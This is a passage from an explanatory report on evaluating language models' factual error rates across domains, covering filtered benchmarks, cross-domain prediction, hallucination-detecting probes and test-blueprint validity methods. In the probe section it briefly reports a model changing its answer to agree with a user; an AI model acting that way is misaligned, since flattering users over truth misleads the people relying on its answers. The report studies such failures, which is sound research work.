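An evaluator can avoid this problem by recording how many questions the filter removes from each domain. In the table, the filter keeps 20% of domain A and 80% of domain B. Multiplying these shares by the filtered error rate of 50% gives the true rates of 10% and 40%. The calculation assumes the model would answer all the removed questions correctly, so the evaluator should keep a sample of them and test each new model on it.

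Without these records, a filtered test can still show how a model handles hard questions within a domain and whether newer models do better on them. In the example, it correctly shows that the model is equally unreliable on the hard questions in both domains. But it can't show which domain is safer for someone who asks a typical mix of questions, or how often that person will get a false answer.

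Filtering can also distort comparisons between models, because it lowers the scores of the models used to find hard questions. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find hard questions for SimpleQA Verified. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on this test than on the original SimpleQA, and two newer Claude models scored about four points lower. Most other models' scores changed by less than two points. This is the pattern we would expect if filtering lowered the scores of the models it used and related models, although Haas and colleagues also made several other changes to the test.

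### What easy questions can reveal

Models get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four versions of the same task. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the chance of getting all four versions right four times in a row was 86% on average.

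A small error rate on easy questions matters most in domains where such questions are common. If the model in the table got 3% of the easy questions wrong, it would make 24 more mistakes in domain A, for a total of 124, and 6 more in domain B, for a total of 406. A test without easy questions would then miss almost a fifth of the mistakes in domain A and hardly any in domain B.

Questions that people find easy aren't reliably easy for models. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do worse on the types that people did better on (a rank correlation of −0.64). People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but the models had more trouble counting objects. An easy question can also have a faulty answer key. After testing the questions on people, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the remaining 251 question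 groups because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems or versions that didn't match.

These results don't give an error rate for easy factual questions. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and most of the other questions test logic or following instructions and require little recall of facts. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had missed at least once, so their test is filtered for difficulty.

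Their method would still be useful in a factuality evaluation. For the average model, about half of the shortfall on repeated tries came from questions it always got wrong and half from questions it got right only some of the time. An evaluator who asks each question once can't distinguish these two kinds of failure. Asking several times would show whether a model lacks the facts in a domain or recalls them unreliably.

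### Isolating the effect of a domain

To find out whether models are worse at law than at medicine for reasons specific to the domain, a researcher would have to hold the other causes constant. They could ask models only for years, such as the year of a court ruling or of a drug's approval, and pair each legal fact with a medical fact that appears about as often in the training text. An exact count requires access to that text, as in *LMEnt*. For commercial models, the researcher would have to estimate frequency from something like page views.

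The same models would then answer both sets of questions, with the same wording, the same instructions about abstaining and the same access to reasoning and search. The researcher would check the reference answers and a sample of the grades in each domain. A model getting a question right wouldn't be a reason to remove it. Each domain would need questions from many topics, since topics within a domain can differ as much as domains do.

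Existing studies meet some of these conditions. Smith and colleagues kept the models, prompt and scoring the same, but their topics differed in the number of correct answers. Fan and colleagues' short test used similar questions in each domain, but it was too small to rule out moderate differences.

A matched comparison helps a researcher explain why error rates differ, but most users want to know how often a model will give them a false answer. If obscure facts come up more often in legal work than in medical work, matching removes a difference that lawyers experience. An evaluator who wants to tell lawyers what error rate to expect should sample the questions that lawyers ask, including the easy ones, without matching them to questions from other domains.

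## Does a model's error rate in one domain predict its error rate in another?

Results in one domain usually predict which models will do better in another, but they don't directly give a model's error rate there. Suppose an evaluator has tested several models on health and wants to know about law. The simplest assumption is that error rates carry over, so a model that gets 10% of health questions wrong also gets 10% of law questions wrong. A weaker assumption is that the ranking carries over, so the models that make the fewest mistakes in health also make the fewest in law. Some researchers hope instead that signals of error carry over, so the internal activity that accompanies a model's wrong answers about health also accompanies its wrong answers about law.

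### Error rates

A model's error rate in one domain isn't a reliable estimate of its rate in another, since the two can differ by 20 percentage points or more. But an evaluator can adjust for how much harder one domain is than the other for models in general. Fan and colleagues' results on law and medicine allow a rough check of this adjustment. Without web search, the average error rate was 55% in law and 88% in medicine. Adding that 33-point gap to each model's rate in law doesn't work, because it gives GPT-5-nano an error rate of 110% in medicine.

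Using odds avoids this problem. The average odds of an error were 55 to 45 (about 1.2) in law and 88 to 12 (about 7.3) in medicine, which is six times as high. The table multiplies each model's odds in law by six and converts the result back to a percentage.

| Model | Law, measured | Medicine, predicted | Medicine, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
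| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.1% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 76.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

The predictions are within three points of the measured rates for the four models without web search. This slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the factor of six comes from averages that include these models. The predictions are far too high for the two models with web search, because searching helped much more in medicine than in law. The adjustment therefore needs results from other models in both domains, under the same conditions.

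### Rankings

The largest recent comparison of rankings uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to astronomy. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects. For each pair of subjects, it calculated the correlation between the models' scores, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. The models had to pick one of four options, so a model's error rate is 100% minus its accuracy, and the error rates correlate just as strongly.

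Xie and colleagues also estimated each model's general ability and compared the overall ranking with the ranking in each subject. The rank correlation was 0.99 for both professional law and professional medicine, but only 0.44 for college mathematics and 0.70 for "global facts", which covers topics such as literacy rates and life expectancy. The global facts result is more worrying for a factuality evaluation than the mathematics one, because its questions test recall, not calculation. The method pulls each subject's ranking towards the overall one, which partly explains the near-perfect agreement in most other subjects. The correlations between raw scores don't have this problem.

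The choice of models probably raised the correlations too. About 98% of the models are variants that members of the public made by retraining or merging a small number of base models. Two variants of one model have learned mostly the same facts, so there is little reason for one to be better at law and the other at medicine. Models that different companies trained on different text could vary more. Some variants may also have been trained on MMLU's questions, which would raise their scores in every subject. One series of models holds 17 of the top 20 places in the overall ranking, and commenters on the leaderboard's discussion page had already questioned its results.

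Scores also correlate because larger models tend to do better across tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult exercises such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. The rank correlation between tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. After Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicts, the average fell to 0.48. These tasks test skills rather than knowledge, so the figures don't apply directly to law or medicine. But size probably has a similar effect on knowledge, so rankings should carry over less well between domains when models are about the same size.

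Kearns also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Kearns interprets this factor as a stand-in for model size, and reports that it was replaced by two large factors (41% and 36%) in an analysis that included size. However, that analysis also rescaled the scores, and rescaling them without including size produced almost the same split (41% and 37%). The single factor may therefore depend more on the scale of the scores than on model size.

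Other researchers have also found one dominant factor. It explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That figure is very uncertain, because the analysis accepted correlations computed from as few as five models.

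A stricter test is to predict results that weren't used to fit the prediction method. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns predicted the scores of the top fifth of models. Predictions based on the models' results on the other 18 tasks were more accurate than predictions based on model size alone for every task, with an average squared error of 1.5 against 3.6. But Kearns needed the scores of the other four fifths of models on the same task to learn how it related to the other 18. The accuracy of the predictions also varied greatly between tasks.

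Rankings were less stable across domains on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall directly. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was 16th of 36 models overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics. Net scores depend on how readily a model abstains as well as on what it knows, so abstention can also change rankings between domains, which it can't do on MMLU.

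General ability was also a poor guide to the overall net score. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's Intelligence Index but had low net scores because they often guessed. The older Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than several models with greater general ability.

For the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis shows net scores by domain as a heat map, with colours scaled separately for each domain from red for the lowest score to green for the highest. The map therefore helps a law firm choose between models, but it doesn't show whether a model is more reliable in law than in health. A model could be green in law and yellow in health and still make more mistakes about law.

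In Fan and colleagues' results, the six entries in the table above rank in almost the same order in law and medicine (a rank correlation of 0.94), even though web search made the predicted error rates inaccurate. Between law and programming, the rank correlation is only 0.37. Six entries are too few for precise figures, and the programming rates count responses instead of claims, but the difference suggests that a ranking carries over better to a similar domain.

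### How leaders can change when scores correlate

Strong correlations don't prevent different models from leading in different domains. The table shows invented error rates for three models.

| Model (invented) | Law | Health | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12% | 23% | 25% | 20% |
| Y | 20% | 19% | 27% | 22% |
| Z | 43% | 48% | 53% | 48% |
| Average | 25% | 30% | 35% | 30% |

X's average error rate is 10 points below the overall average, and law is 5 points easier than the average domain. Together, these suggest that X should get 15% of law questions wrong, but it gets only 12% wrong. The difference of −3 points is the model-by-domain interaction, the part of a model's result in a domain explained neither by how good the model is overall nor by how hard the domain is overall:

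interaction = model's error rate in the domain − model's average − domain's average + overall average

X's interaction is 12 − 20 − 25 + 30 = −3 in law and +3 in health. Y's is +3 in law and −3 in health, and Z's is zero in both. These small interactions are enough to put X ahead in law and Y ahead in health. Yet the correlation between law and health across the three models is 0.93, because Z is far behind in both. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation would expect the leader in law to lead in health too.

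The correlation depends on how much the models differ overall. If the interactions in each domain are independent of one another and equally large on average, then

correlation between two domains = V / (V + I)

where V is the variance of the models' overall error rates and I is the variance of the interactions. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread.) Suppose the interactions have a standard deviation of 4 points. In a mixed group of strong and weak models whose overall error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is 225 / (225 + 16), or 0.93. Among leading models with a standard deviation of only 3 points, it is 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36. The interactions are the same size in both groups. The MMLU models had between 1 billion and 238 billion parameters, so their correlations resemble the first case, but most people who compare models are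 choosing among a few good ones.

Some apparent interactions are due to chance. AA-Omniscience had 1,000 questions per domain on average at launch. If a model gets 36% of them right and 31% wrong, as Claude 4.1 Opus did overall, its net score has a margin of error of about five points either way. The three highest overall net scores all lay between 0 and 4.8, so some of the changes in the top ranks between domains could come from which questions happened to be in the test. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with some models and the scores barely changed, but repeating the same questions doesn't show how much the scores would change with different ones.

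Faulty questions can also look like interactions. In Xie and colleagues' analysis, about a fifth of the MMLU questions did not distinguish better models from worse ones. Models answered only 17% of these correctly on average, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some probably have wrong answer keys or a tempting wrong option. The uninformative questions were especially common in a few subjects, including virology and professional law, so they would affect model rankings more in some domains than in others.

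Real interactions between model and domain seem to remain, though. When Xie and colleagues forced all 56 subjects to share a single ranking, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places. The models that fell furthest had done particularly well on questions that didn't fit the common ranking, many of them in moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics. An evaluator can tell a real interaction from chance by writing a second set of questions for the same domain and checking whether the model's advantage returns.

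### Signals that an answer is wrong

A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, while it writes an answer. Researchers can record these activations, mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and train a small program, called a probe, to recognize the patterns that accompany mistakes. If a probe trained on answers about health also worked on answers about law, it could flag likely mistakes about law before anyone had written an answer key.

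Researchers often test a probe by giving it pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and measuring how often it rates the wrong one as more suspicious. A score of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 is chance. Even if a probe scores well, researchers can't get an error rate from it until they choose how suspicious an answer must be to count as wrong, and the best cut-off may differ between domains.

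In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi tested this kind of transfer in five small models, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons (simple units) in a model's relevant layers were enough to predict its hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi looked for such neurons in six domains, using 1,000 items from each. They measured how strongly each neuron contributed to the model's output, trained one probe per domain using a small number of neurons, and tested every probe on all six domains.

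Probes scored 0.783 on average when tested in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 when tested in another, so most of their advantage over chance disappeared. The gap was at least 0.16 in all five models. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons. However, the domains differed in task as much as in subject, so the change of task may explain some of the gap.

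| Domain | Task | Score in own domain | Average score in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | Choose the correct holding of a court case | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Classify the sentiment of financial news | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice school questions | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Morality | Judge whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.846 | 0.575 |
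| Programming | Decide whether code has a security flaw | 0.585 | 0.507 |

The finance, morality and programming tasks don't test factual accuracy in the way a factuality evaluation does. A model that classifies a neutral news item as good news has misjudged its tone, but it hasn't invented anything. The programming probe also barely worked in its own domain, so little could transfer to other domains.

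Transfer was best between law and science, with average scores of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains need structured logical reasoning. But both tasks are multiple choice, which could explain the result equally well.

Format might also explain why some probes did much worse than chance. In one model, the probe trained on programming scored 0.210 on morality. Vaddi and Vaddi think some neurons are associated with mistakes in one domain and correct answers in the other. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to detect which of two answers the model gave. If most of the model's mistakes were "yes" in the first task and "no" in the second, or the reverse, such a probe would be systematically wrong on the second task.

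Vaddi and Vaddi argue that differences between neurons, unlike differences between answers, can't be due only to how researchers set up the test. But question format can affect a model's internal activity too. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked about the same facts in separate questions and in one long question. They could predict whether the two answers would be both right or both wrong with up to 78% accuracy, based on how similar the model's internal processing was in the two formats. Because the facts were the same, they could not have caused the differences.

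Some of the neuron study's scores are also based on as few as 26 test answers. Retraining a probe on the same data with a different random starting point changed many of the neurons it selected, with an average overlap of 47%, so finding different neurons in two domains is weak evidence that the mistakes have different causes. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched the selected neurons off, the hallucination rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so the neurons may accompany mistakes without causing many of them.

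Probes transfer better when the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect scores in all six transfers between geography, science and history in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But that experiment concerned deliberate falsehoods, and the probe may have detected sentence structure rather than truth.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers used short true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. The same probes nearly failed, scoring about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them.

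These statements came from another language model or an existing dataset, so the experiment mainly shows that the model can recognize false statements. A factuality evaluation measures mistakes in a model's own answers, which the model may be unable to recognize if it never learned the fact.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on models' own answers. The probes transferred between three sets of general factual questions, including SimpleQA, but largely failed to transfer between those sets and questions about biology or mathematics. Differences in format don't seem to fully explain the failures, because probes transferred between the general sets even though only one of them came with passages to read. The biology results therefore suggest that a change of subject can matter too.

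Azizian and colleagues then trained probes on every dataset except the one they tested, and performance still dropped substantially. When they included the target dataset, the probes did almost as well as ones trained only on it. This fits with Ying and colleagues' success in training on all their data together, because that data also included the kinds of statement they tested. In both cases, the probe needed examples from the target domain.

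Other experiments found partial transfer. *ICR Probe* (2025) describes a method whose score fell by an average of 8.6% when applied to an unfamiliar dataset, compared with 10.2% and 11.7% for two older probes. The comparable drop in the neuron study was 28%. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports that signals transferred between English and Arabic, and between Arabic datasets, in some of the six models tested. Broad patterns in a model's internal state transferred best, while the probabilities it assigned to its own words were the least consistent signal.

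A detector that reads only text can have the same problem. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a separate model to judge whether answers agreed with a source. It scored 0.977 on general text and 0.515 on biomedical claims, where it labelled nearly everything a hallucination. Again, the test sets differed in more than subject. ChatGPT had written the false answers in the general set, while the biomedical set paired scientific claims with research abstracts and had only 106 pairs available for testing. A model already trained on medical papers reached 0.808 after further training on 484 biomedical examples.

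An evaluator therefore needs some checked answers from a new domain before relying on any of these detectors there. Those answers also give a direct estimate of the model's error rate, though a rough one if there are few.

### Estimating the error rate in a thinly tested domain

An evaluator with only a few questions in a domain can combine the results with a prediction based on other domains. In an invented example, a model gets 10 of 25 tax questions wrong, an error rate of 40%. The evaluator would have predicted 25% from the model's results in other domains and the difficulty of tax questions for other models. The combined estimate should lie closer to whichever figure is more certain.

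The uncertainty of the test result comes from the small number of questions. Its standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25), or about 9.8 percentage points. Suppose the model's true error rate typically differs from the prediction by a standard deviation of 6 points. The test result then gets a weight of

6² / (6² + 9.8²) = 36 / 132 = 0.27

and the prediction gets the remaining 0.73. The combined estimate is 0.27 × 40% + 0.73 × 25%, or about 29%. Its standard deviation is 5.1 points, so the true rate probably lies between about 19% and 39%. The test result alone would give a much wider range, from about 21% to 59%.

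In this example, the prediction has as much influence as about 67 additional questions. Its influence shrinks as the evaluator asks more questions. The table shows this for a model that keeps getting 40% wrong.

| Questions in the domain | Weight of the test result | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.27 | 29% | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 0.60 | 34% | 3.8 points |
| 400 | 0.86 | 38% | 2.3 points |

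An evaluator should estimate the 6-point figure from data. They can take models that have already answered many tax questions, predict each one's tax error rate from its error rates in other domains, and compare the predictions with the results. If the differences have a standard deviation of 7.2 points, and chance in the test results would alone produce one of 4 points, the typical size of the model-by-domain interaction is √(7.2² − 4²), or about 6 points. An estimate from only three or four models would be little better than a guess.

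The figure should be larger for a domain that is unlike the others. If predictions for tax were typically off by 15 points, the test result would get a weight of 0.70, and the combined estimate would be about 36%. In MMLU, college mathematics and global facts probably need a larger figure, because their rankings differ so much from the overall one.

Xie and colleagues use a more elaborate form of the same idea to estimate how models compare in each MMLU subject. They prove that, up to constant factors, the error of their estimate for a subject is no larger than the smaller of two quantities:

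√(1 / min(N, Jₜ)) and √(1 / min(N, J)) + h

Here N is the number of models, Jₜ is the number of questions in the subject, J is the number of questions in all subjects, and h measures how far the most unusual subject departs from general ability. The first quantity is the error from using only the subject's own questions. The second is the error from pooling all subjects, which reduces chance variation because J is much larger than Jₜ but adds a bias of h. Pooling is worthwhile only if the reduction is larger than the bias.

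In simulations with 100 models and 18 domains of 50 to 100 questions each, the method estimated ability in each domain much more accurately than using that domain's questions alone, at every tested level of difference between domains. Treating all the domains as one worked about as well when the domains were similar, but much worse when they were not. The method chooses how much weight to give other domains by checking which setting best predicts held-out answers.

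Borrowing makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide the unusually weak domains that an evaluator most needs to find. Suppose the model in the tax example actually gets 45% of tax questions wrong, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on the other domains and neglected tax. The result from the 25 questions was fairly close to that rate, but combining it with the prediction lowered the estimate to 29%. An evaluator should therefore publish the test result and the number of questions alongside the combined estimate. If the test result and the combined estimate differ by as much as 11 points, testing more tax questions would show whether the model is unusually weak in tax or was unlucky with the first 25.

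## How can an evaluator show that the chosen domains represent the knowledge in question?

Results in one domain are only a rough guide to results in another, so an evaluator who makes a claim about a whole body of knowledge has to show that the tested domains represent it. Exam writers have dealt with this problem for decades, because no nursing exam can ask about every drug. They want their exams to have high content validity, the degree to which a test's questions are relevant to and representative of the target knowledge. Questions can be relevant without being representative. For example, five hundred questions about the heart are all relevant to medicine, but they don't test knowledge of the lungs.

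### Validity depends on the claim

Test developers in the United States rely on *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association wrote with two other professional bodies. According to this guide, validity applies to a particular interpretation of a test's scores for a particular purpose, not to the test itself. An interpretation is valid if evidence and theory support it.

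Two tests of the same subject may therefore need different content. AERA gives the example of a test that compares school achievement across states. It can include material that some schools neglect, because policymakers want to know about the neglect. A test that decides whether a student graduates should cover only what the student had a chance to learn. Similarly, a developer can reasonably use SimpleQA to find out whether a new model recalls more obscure facts than the last one, but a hospital cannot reasonably use it to find out how often the model would mislead its nurses, even though both are interested in factuality.

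AERA divides the burden of proof between developers and users. The developer has to support the interpretations of scores it recommends and warn against likely misinterpretations. Anyone who interprets the scores in a new way has to justify that interpretation, so a hospital that picks a model because of its SimpleQA score can't rely on OpenAI to justify that choice.

The 2014 edition avoids the term "content validity" because it treats validity as a single judgment that draws on several kinds of evidence. *Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) describes content as one of five kinds. The others concern how test takers arrive at their answers, how the parts of a test relate to one another, how scores relate to other measures, and what happens when people use the test.

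### Messick's two threats

A construct is whatever a test is supposed to measure, such as depression or knowledge of law. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick identifies two main ways a test can fail to measure its construct: construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance.

A test underrepresents a construct when it leaves out an important part of it. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, give the example of the Beck Depression Inventory, a widely used questionnaire. A researcher compared it with the nine diagnostic criteria that psychiatrists used in the early 1980s and found that it covered six well and two partly, but had no question about agitation. A factuality evaluation with no questions about law has the same fault if its developer presents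 the score as a measure of general knowledge.

Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than what the test is meant to measure affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail science questions because the wording is difficult, even though they know the science. It can also make a test too easy, as when a student has already seen the passage on a reading test. A language model can lose points because it put the right answer in the wrong format, or gain points because its training text contained the test questions.

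Messick warns that people can disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Skill in explaining mathematics may distort a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability defined by US mathematics teachers, which includes communication. Misspelled questions raise the same issue for factuality. The misspellings are irrelevant if the evaluator wants to know which facts a model has stored, but a test of how often ordinary users receive false answers should include them, because ordinary users misspell words.

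### Kane's chain of inferences

An evaluator makes several inferences to get from graded answers to a statement such as "this model is reliable enough for our customers". *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) proposes writing these inferences down as an argument and checking whether each one is plausible. The table applies Kane's four types of inference to an invented test on which a model has an error rate of 12%.

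| Inference | What the evaluator assumes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The answers marked wrong really are wrong | Checks of the reference answers and of a sample of grades |
| Generalization | The model would get about 12% wrong on other questions of the same kind | A blueprint, enough questions, and a second set of questions |
| Extrapolation | The model gets about 12% wrong when people use it | Graded answers to a sample of real questions |
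| Decision | An error rate of 12% is low enough for this use | The cost of mistakes, and the error rate of the alternatives |

The second and third inferences are easy to confuse. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains that Kane separates the tasks a test might reasonably have included, given its syllabus, from the wider domain that people care about. A blueprint, the table that sets how many questions each domain and question type receives, mainly helps with the second inference, generalization. *Validation of educational assessments* lists blueprints and sample size as evidence for it.

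Models' scores on AA-Omniscience's public and private questions match closely, which is excellent evidence that the results generalize to more questions of the same kind. But both sets cover the same domains, so the scores would match just as closely even if those domains had little to do with what people ask.

One of Kane's examples is a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick points out that Kane examined seven assumptions behind the test, but not whether it made sense to add up the points. In a total score, a student's strength in one algebra skill can make up for weakness in another that calculus requires. An overall error rate likewise lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A model that gets 2% of questions wrong in five domains and 50% in a sixth has the same 10% average as a model that gets 10% wrong in all six.

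### From a claim to a list of domains

An evaluator first needs a claim precise enough to be proved false. "The assistant is factual" is too vague for any list of domains to support. An evaluator could instead write: "When adults in the United Kingdom ask this assistant a factual question in English and it answers without searching the web, it gives a false answer X% of the time." This claim specifies the country, the language, the users, the tools and the measure.

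Next, the evaluator must define the target knowledge. For this claim, the definition might include any question on which reputable sources agree, and exclude opinions, private information and requests for computer code. Two people applying the definition should get the same result. To check this, the evaluator can have them sort a hundred real questions separately, and can then rewrite the definition where they disagree.

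The evaluator then has to divide the target knowledge into domains. An existing classification is useful because a subject the evaluator forgot will appear in it as a heading with no questions, whereas a list the evaluator wrote would omit that subject too. Medicine has especially detailed classifications of diseases, drugs and procedures.

Alaa and colleagues used one of them, the Unified Medical Language System, to examine MedQA, a popular set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. They extracted the medical concepts from MedQA's questions and from doctors' notes at a large academic hospital, and sorted both into 15 clinical situations, such as making a diagnosis or considering side effects. MedQA covered a range of situations, but it had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The notes also contained many more concepts than MedQA's tidy case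 descriptions. This comparison shows how well MedQA matches the work of doctors at one hospital, but a comparison with patients' questions could give a different result.

A classification lists what exists but doesn't show what people need to know, so licensing bodies carry out a practice analysis, also called a job analysis. For a test of job skills, AERA describes a process in which researchers observe people at work and list their tasks, and experts rate how frequent, important and critical each task is. The developers then draw a sample from the tasks with high ratings. For a licence, they concentrate on whatever led the state to regulate the occupation. For example, the need to check for dangerous drug interactions is a good reason to license pharmacists, but the need to order stock is not, even though ordering may take more of their time.

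Messick points out that developers can look for the tasks that people in a field actually do or for the tasks that distinguish experts from beginners, and that these are usually different. AA-Omniscience is closer to the second approach, since its questions are meant to be answerable only by experts. Its results are therefore less informative about the routine facts that professionals look up every day.

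A general assistant has users instead of practitioners, so the nearest equivalent of a practice analysis is a study of what users ask, such as Ant Group's analysis of 60,000 questions for OmniBench. Such a study misses what people need to know but don't ask about. Someone who doesn't know that a benefit exists won't ask whether they qualify for it, and someone who got a bad answer about tax may stop asking about tax. An evaluator can find some of these needs by asking people who deal with the public, such as librarians, pharmacists and debt advisers, what people most often get wrong or fail to ask.

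### A blueprint for a general assistant

The table shows a blueprint with invented numbers for the British assistant. Each row is a domain and each column is a type of question. "Recently changed" means the correct answer changed in the past two years. "False premise" means the question assumes something untrue, such as "Why do antibiotics cure colds?" Every domain gets 100 questions for simplicity, because how much each domain should count is a separate decision.

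| Domain | Lasting fact | Number or date | Recently changed | False premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Law, money and public services | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Science and technology | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| History | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Arts, sport and entertainment | 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Home, food and travel | 40 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
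| Total | 250 | 145 | 125 | 80 | 600 |

Without the blueprint, question writers might write a third of their questions about dates, as SimpleQA's did. With it, they have to stop at 145 questions about numbers and dates and write 40 about recent changes to laws, taxes and services, even though those take more effort to research. The zero in the history row is deliberate, and readers can see it and object to it.

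Each cell also needs instructions for the question writers. For recently changed health facts, the evaluator might ask for questions about changes to vaccination schedules, screening ages and prescribing advice, with each answer taken from an official page. Without such instructions, a writer could fill the cell with 20 questions about one vaccine. The evaluator can also prevent this by dividing health into topics, using a medical classification.

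Crossing domains with question types also helps readers interpret differences between domains. Suppose that, in every domain, a model gets 40% of questions about recently changed facts wrong and 10% of all other questions wrong. If recent changes account for 40% of the questions in law, money and public services but none in history, the model's error rate is 22% in the former and 10% in history. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the mix of question types, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model has learned less about law than about history. The 22% is still the right figure for someone who asks about public services, provided that 40% of the questions people ask about them concern recent changes.

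### What experts can check

Once the questions are written, experts can check whether they fit the blueprint. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, note that best practice includes this expert review, although some developers might trust a careful procedure to produce a representative test. One simple method is to give experts the questions without their labels and ask them to assign each one to a cell. If they assign 12 of the 40 questions about recent legal changes to other cells, the test covers that cell less well than the blueprint indicates.

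Experts can also rate how necessary the content is. The industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe published a method for this in 1975, when US civil rights law was forcing employers to show that their hiring tests were relevant to the job. He feared that courts would decide what counted as evidence if psychologists couldn't agree. In his method, each expert rates an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If n of N experts choose "essential", the content validity ratio is

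(n − N/2) / (N/2)

Lawshe's content validity ratio is 1 if all the experts call an item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and negative if fewer than half do. If eight of ten do, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5, or 0.6. Lawshe's published minimum for ten experts is 0.62, so the item fails. With nine votes the ratio is 0.8 and the item passes. A recalculated table in *Content Validity of MELLE Instrument for Malaysian ESL Learners Using CVR Method* gives the same minimum.

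The minimum is meant to rule out agreement by chance. If ten experts voted by coin toss, eight or more would vote "essential" 5.5% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%, and nine or more would do so 1.1% of the time. But this calculation treats the rating as a choice between two options, and the experts have three. If all three were equally likely, eight or more experts would choose "essential" only 0.3% of the time, so eight votes would be enough.

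Wilson and colleagues point out that the minimum in Lawshe's table rises steadily as panels get smaller, from 0.29 for 40 experts to 0.78 for nine, but then dips to 0.75 for eight before jumping to 0.99 for seven. They suspect a mistake in calculation or printing. The dip could also occur because experts cast whole votes. Seven votes out of eight give 0.75 and eight out of nine give 0.78, and in both cases a result with one vote fewer could too easily happen by chance.

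An item can pass the minimum without strong agreement among the experts. On a panel of 40, 26 votes are enough, even if the other 14 experts consider the item unnecessary. The method also suits the topics in a blueprint better than individual questions. Drug interactions may be an essential topic for a health test, but no particular question about them is essential, because another would do just as well.

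More importantly, the ratio can't show what is missing, because the experts rate only the items they are given. Every item on a test that omits tax law could still score 1. An evaluator should therefore ask the experts to list the topics they expect before showing them the blueprint.

### When experts join too late

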